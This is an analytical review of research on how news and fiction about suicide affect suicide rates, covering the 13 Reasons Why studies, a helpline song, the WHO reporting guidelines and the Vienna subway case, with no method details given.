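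About 80 of the 94 extra deaths involved a single method that Hannah did not use in the series, and deaths by her method were too rare to analyse. Information about method in the scene therefore probably does not explain most of the increase. But a matching method is also one of the usual signs of imitation, and it is missing for these deaths.

Men and women in their twenties, and men and women aged 30 or over, all had more suicides than expected, by between 2% and 7%. None of these four increases was significant alone, and the paper reports no increase in older age groups, which would suggest that the series was responsible. But together the four increases come to about 325 deaths, or 3%, so something may have raised suicides slightly at all ages that spring. One possible cause is the death by suicide of the musician Chris Cornell in May, which the model did not take into account. If teenagers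 shared in a general rise of 3%, it would explain about a fifth of their increase.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, used data from 2013 to 2017 and a narrower age group, 10 to 17. After adjusting for season and a steady trend, they found a 28.9% jump in the suicide rate in April 2017 (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). Homicides, which they used as a check on other social changes, did not jump. Using a second model to forecast suicides for the rest of the year, they estimated that there were 195 more than expected between April and December.

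The estimate of 195 excess deaths is much less reliable than the April result. Only 58 of those deaths occurred in April, and the rate was above the forecast again in December, long after people had stopped discussing the series online. That looks more like a forecast that was too low than like contagion. The paper's confidence interval, 168 to 222, is also far too narrow. It matches the result of treating the 195 deaths as a simple count, but they are the difference between about 1,346 recorded deaths and a forecast. Random variation in the recorded deaths alone would widen the interval to roughly 123 to 267, and error in the forecast would widen it further.

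The communication researcher Daniel Romer then reanalysed the same monthly data in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide following release of 13 Reasons Why* (2020). He removed a curved upward trend from the boys' rates and a straight one from the girls', along with the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. The April rise among boys remained but was no larger than the one in March, before the series came out. There was no rise over April to June as a whole. Girls had a small rise in April that was not statistically significant.

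Romer later obtained weekly data for 2013 to 2018. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings* (2022), adolescent suicides usually rise in spring, and Romer found no remaining effect of the series after accounting for this.

| Analysis | Ages | Basis for the expected number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | 10–19 | Monthly data from 1999, trend and season | 13.3% more in April–June |
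| Bridge and colleagues, first model | 10–17 | Monthly data from 2013, steady trend and season | 28.9% jump in April |
| Bridge and colleagues, second model | 10–17 | Forecast from data up to February 2017 | 195 more in April–December |
| Romer, monthly | 10–17 | Curved trend for boys, straight for girls, no season | Boys: April no higher than March; no rise over April–June |
| Romer, weekly | 10–19 | Trend and season, data up to 2018 | No effect |

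Much of the disagreement is about how to estimate the underlying trend. Suicides among males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017, and the researchers had to decide how much of that rise would have happened without the series. Bridge and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward, so any acceleration would count as an effect of the series, whatever caused it. Romer fitted the trend curve to all five years, including the nine months after the release. If the series had a lasting effect, the curve would include part of it, and the analysis would underestimate the effect.

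The other difficulty is that March was high too. Bridge and colleagues counted it first as a month before the release, then as a month after it, and then left it out, with similar results each time. April was therefore high however they treated March, but this doesn't explain the high figure for March itself. In their reply to Romer, *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues point out that Netflix was showing trailers throughout March. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that Google searches related to suicide did not rise noticeably until 6 April. Trailers alone seem unlikely to have had as large an effect as the series.

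Romer's other main objection is weaker. Bridge and colleagues had expected a larger effect in girls, and Romer considers an effect in boys alone implausible for a story about a girl. But the study's rate ratios were 1.35 for boys and 1.15 for girls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results fit an effect in both sexes about as well as an effect in boys alone. A boy in the series also attempts suicide, so male viewers had a male character to identify with.

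The weekly analysis has not ended the dispute. Both original teams had already adjusted for season, so a normal spring rise cannot by itself explain their results. The models must differ in their estimates of that rise or in how they handle the trend. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the Editor Re* Romer's paper, argue that Romer's paper gives no valid reason to doubt the earlier findings.

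The series may also have harmed some viewers and helped others. Romer and colleagues surveyed people aged 18 to 29 before and after the second season. Suicide risk rose among those who stopped watching partway and fell among those who finished. People who felt worse may have been more likely to stop, so this does not show that finishing the season helped. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023), a review of 27 articles on the series, also found both harmful and helpful outcomes.

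Suicides among American teenagers were probably unusually high in April 2017, and the series may well have contributed. The evidence that it did is weaker than the evidence for an effect of celebrity deaths.

### Pooling the studies of fiction

*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found 12 studies that compared suicides or attempts before and after a fictional portrayal. The main estimates left out studies with a serious risk of bias, as in the 2020 meta-analysis of news reports.

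| Outcome | Studies included | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 2 with moderate risk of bias | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) |
| Suicides | All 6 | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) |
| Suicide attempts | 2 with moderate risk of bias | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) |
| Suicide attempts | All 6 | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47) |

The review concludes that portrayals of suicide in entertainment were associated with 9% to 27% more suicides in their target audience. However, both studies behind that range are about *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Canada. Their agreement is limited support, because anything else that affected North American teenagers in the spring of 2017 could have affected both countries. Two researchers who had led these studies also co-wrote the review. It reports new versions of both analyses with a separate term for March, which accounts for the trailers but doesn't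 resolve the dispute about the trend.

The other four studies of suicides had a serious risk of bias, mostly because they did not adjust for long-term trends or other influences. Only the German one found an increase. There were also signs of publication bias.

The older studies often combined very different stories, which could hide an effect. In a study of American soap operas, only two of the 15 storylines included a fatal attempt. *The Befrienders*, a 1972 BBC series, showed the work of the Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, but one episode ended in a suicide. A study found no significant rise in suicides in Edinburgh afterwards, but it was too weak to show that stories about helpers are safer.

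### A song about calling for help

In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", a song named after the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. It begins with a caller who no longer wants to live. In the video, a young man who is bullied for being gay prepares to die, calls the line instead, and recovers. The song reached number three in the American charts.

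In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) compared daily Lifeline calls and suicides with the numbers expected from earlier years. To find the days when the song got most attention, they plotted nearly 82,000 tweets about it and judged by eye when each peak began and ended. They had registered three events in advance as their main interest: the song's release (3 days), Logic's performance at the MTV Video Music Awards in August (28 days) and his performance at the Grammy Awards in January 2018 (3 days). These 34 days contained 56% of the tweets.

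Over the 34 days, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5% (0.8% to 10.1%). Calls and suicides tend to rise together after celebrity suicides, so a rise in calls alongside a fall in suicides is the pattern expected from a Papageno effect.

The result for calls is fairly convincing. The effect was strongest after the MTV awards, when attention lasted longest, and the pattern was similar when the researchers counted each caller only once a day. The result is also unsurprising, since millions of people had just heard the number.

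The fall in suicides is much less certain. The estimates for the three events were all negative, but none was significant on its own. Tweets also peaked twice at lower levels, when the video came out and when news outlets reported that calls had risen, and suicides were above the expected number during both peaks.

| Event | Days | Tweets per day | Change in suicides (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
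| Song release | 3 | 1,151 | −33 (−77 to 11) |
| Video release | 5 | 1,016 | +37 (−24 to 98) |
| MTV awards | 28 | 1,324 | −150 (−364 to 63) |
| News about the rise in calls | 3 | 800 | +35 (−9 to 80) |
| Grammy Awards | 3 | 1,883 | −30 (−75 to 14) |

When the researchers combined all five events, the fall was no longer significant. The separate estimates add up to about 141 fewer deaths, or 2.5%. The researchers had good reason to focus on the three main events because they had chosen them in advance. But the video tells the story of recovery most fully, and its release attracted almost as many tweets per day as the song's.

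The size of the fall is also hard to believe. The researchers had no breakdown by age, but they think young people probably heard the song more. People under 30 account for about 22% of American suicides, going by the expected numbers in the 2019 study of *13 Reasons Why*. If the song affected only them, 245 fewer deaths would mean their suicides fell by about a quarter. The extra calls cannot easily explain the fall, because one in 40 would have had to prevent a death that would otherwise have occurred within those weeks. The song may have reached older people, or encouraged listeners to talk to family and friends, but the true effect was probably smaller than 5.5%.

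Other events could explain part of the fall. The researchers allowed for several celebrity suicides, *13 Reasons Why* and National Suicide Prevention Week, which fell within the 28 days after the MTV awards. They did not allow for Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, which struck Texas and Florida in late August and September 2017 and might have changed both calls and suicides. Three of the researchers worked for the organisation that runs the Lifeline, and that organisation had an interest in a positive result.

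### Harmful and hopeful stories compared

The song and the series share a theme, came out within a month of each other, and were followed by opposite changes in suicides. Researchers had predicted the direction of each change. This is some evidence that the two kinds of story affect whole populations differently, and it is consistent with the experiments in which stories of recovery slightly reduced suicidal ideation.

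However, almost everything at this level depends on two cases. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the only studies of suicides with less than a serious risk of bias are about *13 Reasons Why*. The only hopeful case is the song, which attracted researchers partly because it was exceptionally successful. Nobody knows how many other hopeful songs and dramas made no difference. The estimated effects are also out of proportion to the attention each work received. More than 15 times as many people tweeted about the series as about the song, yet the song supposedly prevented over twice as many deaths as the series caused among teenagers.

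The two works also differ in much more than their attitude to suicide. One is a 13-episode drama in which a girl dies, and the other is a song of a few minutes, titled with a crisis line number, in which a caller survives. Comparing them is like comparing report C with report E in the footballer example and printing a helpline number under E, so it does not isolate the effect of framing. The Viennese film experiment had the same weakness.

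In 2019 Netflix cut the scene of Hannah's death from the first season, creating two versions of the same story. These could have allowed a better comparison, but the cut came more than two years after the release, when most of the audience had already seen the original. It also removed information about the method without changing the meaning of her death.

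## What the WHO reporting guidelines ask for and why

The best-known guidelines for journalists are in WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a booklet with six "dos", eight "don'ts" and a review of the research. Only two of its fourteen instructions are wholly about framing. Most of the others are about what to leave out, where to place a story or what to add to it.

### Four editions

The booklet grew out of a suicide prevention initiative that WHO began in 1999. Diego de Leo of Griffith University in Australia wrote the first edition, published in 2000. Jane Pirkis led the 2008 revision for the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), and Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Daniel Reidenberg led the 2017 and 2023 revisions.

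WHO assumed from the start that the content of coverage matters. The Government of Canada's *Reporting of suicides in the media* (2019) repeats a passage from the first edition of the WHO guidelines (2000) that attributes increases in suicidal behaviour to "certain types of news coverage" rather than to coverage in general. There was little direct evidence for this at the time. The Australian, Austrian and Toronto studies, which compared the content of reports with later suicides, came out between 2006 and 2018.

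The 2008 list, which the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) reproduces, already included most of today's warnings and the advice to tell readers where to find help, but not the advice to include stories of recovery. WHO added that in *Preventing suicide* (2017), seven years after the Austrian study that named the Papageno effect.

In 2023 WHO added separate warnings against giving a single cause for a suicide and against reporting the details of a suicide note. It also became more confident in the evidence that the media affect suicide prevention, changing "increasing evidence" in the 2017 edition to "overwhelming and ever-increasing evidence" in the 2023 edition. But it became more careful about recovery stories. The research summary now puts small reductions in suicidal ideation first and describes the evidence on suicidal behaviour as "emerging".

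The 2023 edition of the WHO guidelines is still the latest. IASP's *Suicide and The Role of The Media* (2026), a brief for World Suicide Prevention Day, tells journalists to follow it. Some local guidelines are more recent. In September 2026 a research centre at the University of Hong Kong extended its recommendations to social media users and platform operators, according to RTHK's *Suicide reporting guidelines expanded for social media* (2026).

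### Four kinds of change

Ten of the fourteen instructions each ask for one main kind of change.

| Kind of change | What WHO asks for | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Leave details out | No method, location, suicide note, or photographs, recordings and links | Method information and other details |
| Reduce prominence | No top billing and no needless repetition | Exposure |
| Change the wording or explanation | Nothing that sensationalises, romanticises or normalises suicide or makes it look like a solution; no single cause | Framing |
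| Add or substitute material | Where to find help, facts about prevention, stories of coping | Information for the reader, story selection |

Two more instructions, on headlines and celebrity deaths, combine several kinds. The last two protect bereaved or formerly suicidal interviewees and the journalists themselves.

Only a change of wording or explanation is framing in the strict sense, because the death, the details and the position on the page stay the same. Leaving out a suicide note is a less clear case. WHO objects to quoting notes partly because doing so can romanticise a death, so leaving one out may change how readers understand the death. But it also removes content, and a study could not separate the two effects.

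### Leaving out details

WHO is more concerned about the suicide method than any other detail in a report. If editors mention it anyway, WHO advises them to do so only once, in general terms and in the middle of the story. The evidence for this advice is moderate. After a celebrity's suicide, suicides by the same method rise more than suicides overall. Headlines that gave the method were associated with more suicides in Toronto and in the American youth clusters, but not in Austria.

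WHO also warns that new methods can spread quickly through sensational reports. The case for leaving out the method is probably strongest when the method is new, because ordinary variation cannot easily explain a run of deaths by a method that hardly anyone had used before. The 2020 meta-analysis excluded studies of new methods, so its 30% figure does not reflect them.

Evidence for the other omissions is thinner. The British study of a single location found no sign that naming the place in a headline made a difference. The American cluster study found more detailed reports where clusters followed, but its measure of detail combined several things, including the person's name, the method and whether there was a note.

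In *Dangerous Words?*, one of two experiments that tested detailed reports directly, Anestis, Bryan and colleagues (2015) gave people an article about suicide that broke the reporting guidelines, the same article without the violations, or an article about a death from cancer, and followed them for a month. The researchers concluded that some guidelines may be unnecessary. Among participants at risk of suicide, some violations were associated with a lower self-rated likelihood of a future attempt, but that result concerns only a subgroup and could well be due to chance.

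In *Effects of exposure to multiple, graphic suicide news articles*, Williams, Gauthier and Witte randomly assigned 420 people to read several articles that were either about suicide or neutral. They found no significant differences in suicide risk, and vulnerable readers did not react differently from others. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect. A very small effect would be enough to produce the increases seen in whole populations. Still, the results are evidence against a strong effect of graphic reports on the average reader.

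### Reducing prominence

WHO asks newspapers to put stories about suicide on inside pages and broadcasters to run them later in the programme. It advises against live blogs of a high-profile suicide and against news alerts about the method. It also asks online outlets to switch off, or at least monitor, public comments on stories about suicide.

The volume of coverage has the most consistent link with suicides in observational studies, but the deaths that get the most coverage are often unusual in other ways. Live Science's *Teen Suicide Clusters Linked to Newspaper Reports* describes how Gould and colleagues partly addressed this in their study of youth clusters. They compared heavily covered suicides with those that got little attention and found no difference in method or location. The heavier coverage therefore probably did not just reflect more dramatic deaths, although the people who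 died might still have been better known.

### Changing the wording or explanation

The 2023 booklet recommends "died by suicide" over "committed suicide", which suggests a crime, and "increasing suicide rates" over "suicide epidemic". WHO also asks journalists not to describe an attempt as successful or unsuccessful, or present suicide as a common reaction to trouble. When a celebrity dies by suicide, it wants them to present the death as a preventable tragedy.

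*The role of language in suicide reporting* (Arendt, Scherr and colleagues, 2018) tested framing in an experiment with 451 German speakers, who each read three short news articles. In three of the four groups, the articles reported the same suicides and differed only in the German word for suicide, which appeared 15 times. One group read the neutral *Suizid*, another *Selbstmord* ("self-murder") and the third *Freitod* ("free death"). The control group read about murders.

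When readers summarised the articles, they tended to repeat the word they had seen. Those who had read *Freitod* also expressed more support for suicide by people with incurable diseases. This is good evidence that a single word can change what readers think of suicide, at least for a few minutes, but it is much weaker evidence about imitation. Arendt and colleagues measured three kinds of attitude and emphasise an effect on the one they had expected to be easiest to change. They did not measure suicidal ideation, and for safety they excluded 76 people with high scores for hopelessness, who might have reacted most strongly.

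No comparable evidence links wording to deaths. The few associations in the Austrian and Toronto studies were weak or inconsistent. Findings conflict on unfavourable descriptions of the person who died. Such descriptions were associated with fewer suicides in Toronto, but Live Science reports that clusters were more likely in the American study where newspapers mentioned a young person's unfavourable characteristics.

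Experts also disagree about wording. In *Systematic comparison of recommendations for safe messaging about suicide in public communications*, Mishara and Dargis compared 24 guidelines for public messages, 11 guidelines on terminology and 44 research papers. No recommendation appeared in every guideline. Some guidelines recommended the phrase "suicide attempt", as WHO does, and others advised against it. None of the papers had data that could support or refute any recommendation. The review concerns messages meant to inform and educate the public, so it does not cover all the research on news.

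There are good reasons to follow several of the wording rules even if they don't prevent imitation. Attributing a suicide to a single cause is usually inaccurate, and the phrase "committed suicide" can hurt bereaved families. WHO also argues that stigma keeps people from seeking help.

### Adding help information and recovery stories

Recovery stories are the only item on the list with randomised evidence of lower suicidal ideation, but the effect is small and shows little sign of lasting. WHO overstates this evidence when it writes that eight trials "have identified protective impacts". Of the six trials with results on ideation in vulnerable people, only one had a confidence interval that excluded zero, although some trials reported other benefits. WHO also warns against making survivors seem heroic or miraculous, because readers in crisis may then feel that they cannot recover.

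The Austrian and Toronto studies do not clearly support printing helpline numbers. The main argument for printing them is that some readers will need one. WHO recommends listing only a few services because readers may not know which to choose from a long list.

### One paragraph, rewritten

Suppose a newspaper prints this invented item on its front page, with the dangerous details replaced here by brackets:

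> **Heartbroken baker in suicide horror at [place]**
>
> A baker aged 34 committed suicide at [place] on Sunday because his wife had left him. He [method]. In a note he wrote [quotation]. "He is at peace now," a friend said. He is the third person to die there this year.

A version that follows the guidelines might appear on page 9:

> **Tributes to baker, 34**
>
> A baker aged 34 died by suicide on Sunday. His marriage had recently ended, but a suicide always has several causes. "We will miss him terribly," a friend said. Suicidal crises often pass, and anyone who is struggling can call [crisis line] at any hour.

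| Original | Revision | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Front page | Page 9 | Prominence |
| "Suicide horror" and the place in the headline | "Tributes to baker, 34" | Wording, and details left out |
| The place | Deleted | Details left out |
| The method | Deleted | Details left out |
| Words from the note | Deleted | Details left out |
| The number of deaths at the place | Deleted | Details left out |
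| "Committed suicide" | "Died by suicide" | Wording |
| "Because his wife had left him" | The end of the marriage as one of several causes | Explanation |
| "He is at peace now" | "We will miss him terribly" | Meaning of the death |
| – | Crises often pass, and a crisis line | Addition |

Three of the ten edits change only the framing, and the new headline partly does. Even the change to the friend's words is a borderline case, because the reporter has chosen a different quotation. If a newspaper made all ten edits to every report and suicides then fell, nobody could tell which edits had helped. A recovery story would be a bigger change than any of these edits, because it would replace the report altogether.

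### Myths and flooding

A reporter who added a positive frame to every story could still break two of WHO's rules, one of which concerns myths. The sentence "It is a myth that suicidal people are determined to die" corrects a false belief but also repeats it. WHO prefers that reporters state only the fact, for example that suicidal people are often ambivalent about dying, because it says readers of "myths versus facts" articles tend to remember the myths. It cites no study for this, and its own annex lists eight myths about suicide, each followed by the facts.

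Research on other subjects gives this advice only limited support. *COVID-19 myth-busting* reviews early studies in which repeating a myth seemed to backfire. In one, people who read a leaflet correcting flu myths mistook some of the myths for facts half an hour later and were less willing to be vaccinated. Later researchers had trouble replicating such effects, and some found that a correction works better if it restates the myth. Leading with the fact is still a sensible precaution when reporting on suicide, where a remembered myth could do more harm. But the evidence does not justify avoiding corrections altogether. Participants interviewed for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* valued articles that corrected myths, and some went on to discuss suicide with friends and family.

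WHO also warns that flooding a community with reports about suicide can do harm, even if they are educational or encourage people to seek help. Again it cites no study and does not say how many reports are too many. The warning is plausible because frequent messages could make suicide seem more common, and in one Vienna trial even an article emphasising prevention had that effect. However, days with a larger share of American tweets about prevention had slightly fewer suicides. But that study measured the mix of tweets, and a larger share of prevention messages need not mean more messages about suicide overall.

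Editors cannot prevent excessive coverage by checking articles one at a time, because each article may be harmless even when there are too many in total. The rule against excessive coverage also conflicts somewhat with WHO's wish for more stories of recovery. Replacing some reports of deaths with recovery stories would satisfy both, but adding recovery stories to the existing coverage might not.

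### What WHO says about the 13% figure

In its review of the research, WHO writes that suicides rise by 13% on average after "sensationalist" reporting on a celebrity's suicide. The figure comes from the 2020 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, which did not grade the reports for sensationalism. They wrote that the risk of suicide rose "after the media reported a death of a celebrity by suicide". *Suicide and the media* (2020), the University of Bristol's press release about the study, uses similarly neutral wording. Pitman and colleagues write that the rise followed "extensive reporting".

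The extra word changes the meaning, because readers of the WHO booklet could reasonably conclude that careful reporting avoids the 13% rise, but the meta-analysis did not test this. Much coverage of celebrity deaths is probably sensational, so WHO may have described it fairly, but the figure for sensational reports alone could be higher or lower. The booklet also calls the studies high-quality, although the meta-analysis rated none of them as having a low risk of bias.

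WHO also describes the 10% rise in suicides after Robin Williams's death as following sensationalist reporting, although that estimate did not account for what newspapers printed either. It states elsewhere that reports written according to guidelines "do not usually lead to further suicides". To show this, researchers would have to compare suicides after reports that followed the guidelines with suicides after reports that did not. The studies that graded reports found little support for most of the individual rules.

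### The guideline's authors and their research

Niederkrotenthaler, who co-led the last two editions, also led the 2020 meta-analysis and much of the research on recovery stories. He is an author of 14 of the 53 works in the 2023 reference list, which includes one of his papers twice. The overlap is greatest in the part on hope and recovery, which cites seven works. He co-wrote six of them, and Pirkis, who led the 2008 edition, co-wrote the other.

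The booklet describes both the 13% figure and the recovery trials more favourably to the guidelines than the data allow. This does not show that anyone intended to mislead, but people who judge their own findings may notice the strengths more readily than the weaknesses, and an outside reviewer might have questioned the wording.

There are also good reasons not to worry too much. The field is small, and WHO would have trouble finding experts who had not published in it. Dozens of other people reviewed the text, including a *Guardian* journalist and Samaritans staff. Niederkrotenthaler's group has also published results that do not favour the guidelines, such as the null result for general reporting.

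Most of the warnings are older than his involvement, and other researchers have also found that suicides rise after celebrity deaths. The economists Ha and Yang estimated that suicides in South Korea rose 16.4% within a day of reports of these deaths. The overlap is therefore a bigger concern for recovery stories than for the warnings about harmful coverage, and the best remedy would be trials by independent groups.

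### Journalists' objections

Many journalists are not convinced that they need to change how they report suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that journalists in several countries with guidelines have argued that the evidence is not compelling enough. Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, noted that no conclusive study had tied contagion to media coverage, then presented Gould's study of youth clusters as the one that did. Gould was more cautious, saying "we cannot show causality" in a statement quoted by Medical Xpress (2014).

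The objection is weak against the general claim that heavily covered celebrity suicides lead to more deaths, but much stronger against particular rules. An editor can accept the general claim and still reasonably doubt that moving a photograph will save a life. But readers usually lose very little when a story leaves out the method, so even moderate evidence is enough to justify a rule against including it.

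WHO accepts that some suicides are newsworthy and wants journalists to balance the public's right to know against the risk of harm. For most deaths, journalists can follow the booklet's rules and still report the main facts. The Canadian crisis service 988.ca tells journalists that harm can come from sharing excessive details widely, not from talking openly about suicide.

This reply is weaker when the story depends on the details. WHO advises caution in reporting suicides in prisons and mental health facilities. But if several people have died in one prison, a newspaper has to name the prison to hold anyone responsible, and it may have to describe a failure that made the deaths possible. It can still leave out instructions and keep the story off the top of the front page. The rule against attributing a suicide to a single cause raises a similar problem if an inquest finds that bullying or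 neglect played a large part. A reporter can cover that finding fully without claiming that nothing else contributed.

Some researchers want more than voluntary guidelines. In *Suicide and the media*, an editorial published with the 2020 meta-analysis, Gunnell and Biddle call detail, sensationalism and accounts of the method "unnecessary and harmful". According to Healthcare in Europe (2020), they suggest that tighter control of reporting may be necessary. Journalists have reason to resist a broad legal restriction, because a law would have to specify which content is harmful, and there is little evidence for banning any particular detail other than information about the method.

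## Whether reporting guidelines have reduced suicides

Guidelines can prevent suicides only if journalists follow them and the change in coverage affects readers. Most evaluations test only the first condition, by measuring what newspapers print. The best-known evaluation that measured deaths comes from Vienna.

### The Vienna subway

Suicides on the Vienna subway rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. On 26 May 1987, Mayor Helmut Zilk urged journalists not to play up these deaths, according to the city's press bulletin, Rathauskorrespondenz (1987). He warned that detailed reports could show people in crisis an apparent way out, and said the city had no means of actively preventing such acts. The same bulletin lists an item the city itself had sent to newsrooms about someone who survived a suicide attempt on the subway.

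In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention drew up guidelines and began talks with newspapers. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reported that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck) also counted attempts, and found that the combined number fell by more than 80% from the first half of the year to the second and stayed low until 1996. Austria's current guidelines, *Leitfaden zur Berichterstattung über Suizid* (Tomandl, Kapitany and colleagues, 2025), add that the numbers have stayed low although the network has gained stations and passengers.

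These percentages come from small counts. Niederkrotenthaler, Sonneck and colleagues, in *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations*, recorded 185 suicides and 107 attempts from 1979 to 2009, or about three suicides every six months. A 75% fall could therefore mean a drop from eight deaths to two. If the risk had been the same in both halves of the year, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in 18. The association also intervened because the numbers were unusually high, and such numbers tend to fall on their own.

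Chance is much less likely to explain decades of low numbers on a growing network. A 2007 time-series analysis by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck found an abrupt drop in subway suicides and a change in their trend, both with p-values below 0.001. Some other lasting change in 1987 could have had the same effect. Physical barriers are the obvious candidate, but Zilk's remark suggests that the city had no plans for them in May. The change in coverage is probably the best explanation, even without another city for comparison.

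It is less clear how many lives the guidelines saved. Sonneck's *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)* surveyed every article on suicide in Austria's two largest daily newspapers and concluded that if reports had any influence, it was substantial only for particular methods. Some people who would otherwise have killed themselves on the subway may have died by another method.

### Gentler coverage or less of it

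Researchers often cite Vienna as evidence that better reporting prevents suicides. In *News for life*, Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr present it as a case of high-quality reporting, although they note that Etzersdorfer and Sonneck did not systematically analyse what the newspapers printed. Tomandl and colleagues credit "changed" and "restrained" reporting.

In their 1994 paper, Sonneck and colleagues describe a more drastic change, in which the talks ended in an agreement "to abstain from reporting on cases of suicide". The guidelines recommended short reports or none, and in 1988 the press reported no subway suicides. The 2007 analysis found significant changes in the amount and quality of coverage. Coverage therefore became rarer and gentler, but reports of subway suicides seem to have almost disappeared.

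In the footballer example, this is like publishing neither report B nor report C. The Vienna case is fairly good evidence that exposure matters, but hardly any evidence about framing, because an unpublished report has no framing. Recovery stories are also unlikely to explain the fall, because nobody had yet proposed the Papageno effect and the agreement was about what to leave out.

### Austria as a whole

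The 2007 analysis also estimated that Austria as a whole had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines (95% confidence interval 13 to 149), a fall of roughly 4% from about 2,000 a year. A drop in subway suicides cannot account for this, since only 185 people died on the subway in 31 years. The national fall was concentrated in the area where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers, which is where any effect of the guidelines should be strongest.

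However, Austria's suicide rate, which had been rising slowly, began a long decline in 1987, and rates in Germany, Switzerland and Hungary also fell over the following decades. If better treatment or social changes caused some of Austria's decline, a model that estimates the guidelines' effect from a break in 1987 could overstate it. The regional pattern makes this less likely, but cities and rural areas may have differed in other ways.

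A 4% reduction is also large compared with the known effects of imitation. If heavy coverage of celebrity deaths raised a country's suicides by 13% in two months of each year, preventing the entire rise would lower the annual total by about 2%. Phillips's figures imply an even smaller maximum reduction, because the 1,300 extra deaths he found over 21 years were about 0.3% of American suicides in that period. For guidelines to prevent 4% of suicides, ordinary reports would probably have to cause many deaths as well, and the evidence for that is weak.

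### What guidelines change in newspapers

Scotti Requena and colleagues conducted the first meta-analysis of studies that compared reporting or suicides before and after the release of guidelines. They searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 15 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen measured the quality of reporting and three measured suicides, including two that measured both.

To measure changes in reporting, the researchers compared the share of articles that followed each WHO recommendation before and after the guidelines. A ratio above 1 means a larger share followed it afterwards.

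| Recommendation | Studies | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Tell stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Take particular care with celebrity deaths | 5 | 1.79 (0.82 to 3.91) |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | 5 | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) |
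| Avoid prominence and repetition | 6 | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.12) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Leave out the location | 7 | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.38) |
| Do not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise | 11 | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Do not give a single cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) |
| Avoid photographs, recordings and links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
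| Leave out details of a suicide note | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

The researchers found evidence that articles followed three recommendations more often after the guidelines: giving facts about prevention, leaving out the method and not blaming the suicide on a single cause. The ratio of 1.33 for the method means that if half of articles left it out before the guidelines, about two-thirds did afterwards. Information about where to find help may have increased even more, but results varied so much between studies that the estimate is compatible with no change.

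The evidence on the two framing recommendations is weaker. The reduction in sensational, romantic or normalising language could be due to chance. The reduction in single-cause explanations was statistically significant, but there were possible signs of publication bias. Prominence did not improve, so guidelines in other countries have not reproduced the change that probably mattered most in Vienna.

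Some of these estimates depend on the researchers' judgement about which of each country's rules matched WHO's wording. Where several rules matched the same recommendation, they picked one at random. In five studies, the second measurement came some time after the guidelines were released, and in one from South Korea the gap was eight and a half years. Newspapers can change for many other reasons in that time. The researchers had also planned to test whether training journalists made guidelines more effective, but it was unclear in too many studies whether any training had taken place.

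### What happened to suicides

Across the three studies that measured suicides, the pooled rate ratio was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11), which is compatible with anything from a fall of 16% to a rise of 11%. Almost all of the variation between the studies (98.6%) was beyond what chance would produce, so the average does not describe any of them well. The usual way of calculating such an interval also tends to make it too narrow when there are only three studies.

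The three studies behind the pooled figure had all modelled earlier trends in suicide, but the meta-analysis simply compared suicide rates before and after each set of guidelines. For Austria, it compared the 17 years before the guidelines with the 18 years after them. Anything that contributed to the country's long decline in suicides therefore counts as an effect of the guidelines.

Scotti Requena and colleagues write that they cannot draw firm conclusions about suicides and that further research is urgently needed, but they conclude that the evidence suggests guidelines "cause no harm" and probably bring benefits. This judgement is reasonable, since it is hard to see how most of the recommendations could cause deaths, but the figures do not establish it. Members of the team had co-written all three studies of suicides.

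They suggest that Austria had the largest fall because the people who wrote the guidelines worked closely with journalists there. This could be right, but three studies are too few to test it. Austria also differs from Canada, where the other two studies took place, because Vienna's newspapers agreed to stop reporting some deaths.

### Two evaluations in Canada

The Canadian Psychiatric Association issued guidelines in 2009. *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* (2021) examined 988 articles from 12 major publications between 2002 and 2015 and found that reporting quality improved after the guidelines.

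The results for deaths were less encouraging. Scotti Requena and colleagues write that Canada's guidelines were not as successful as Austria's. They think the likely reasons are problems putting the guidelines into practice and opposition from some journalists.

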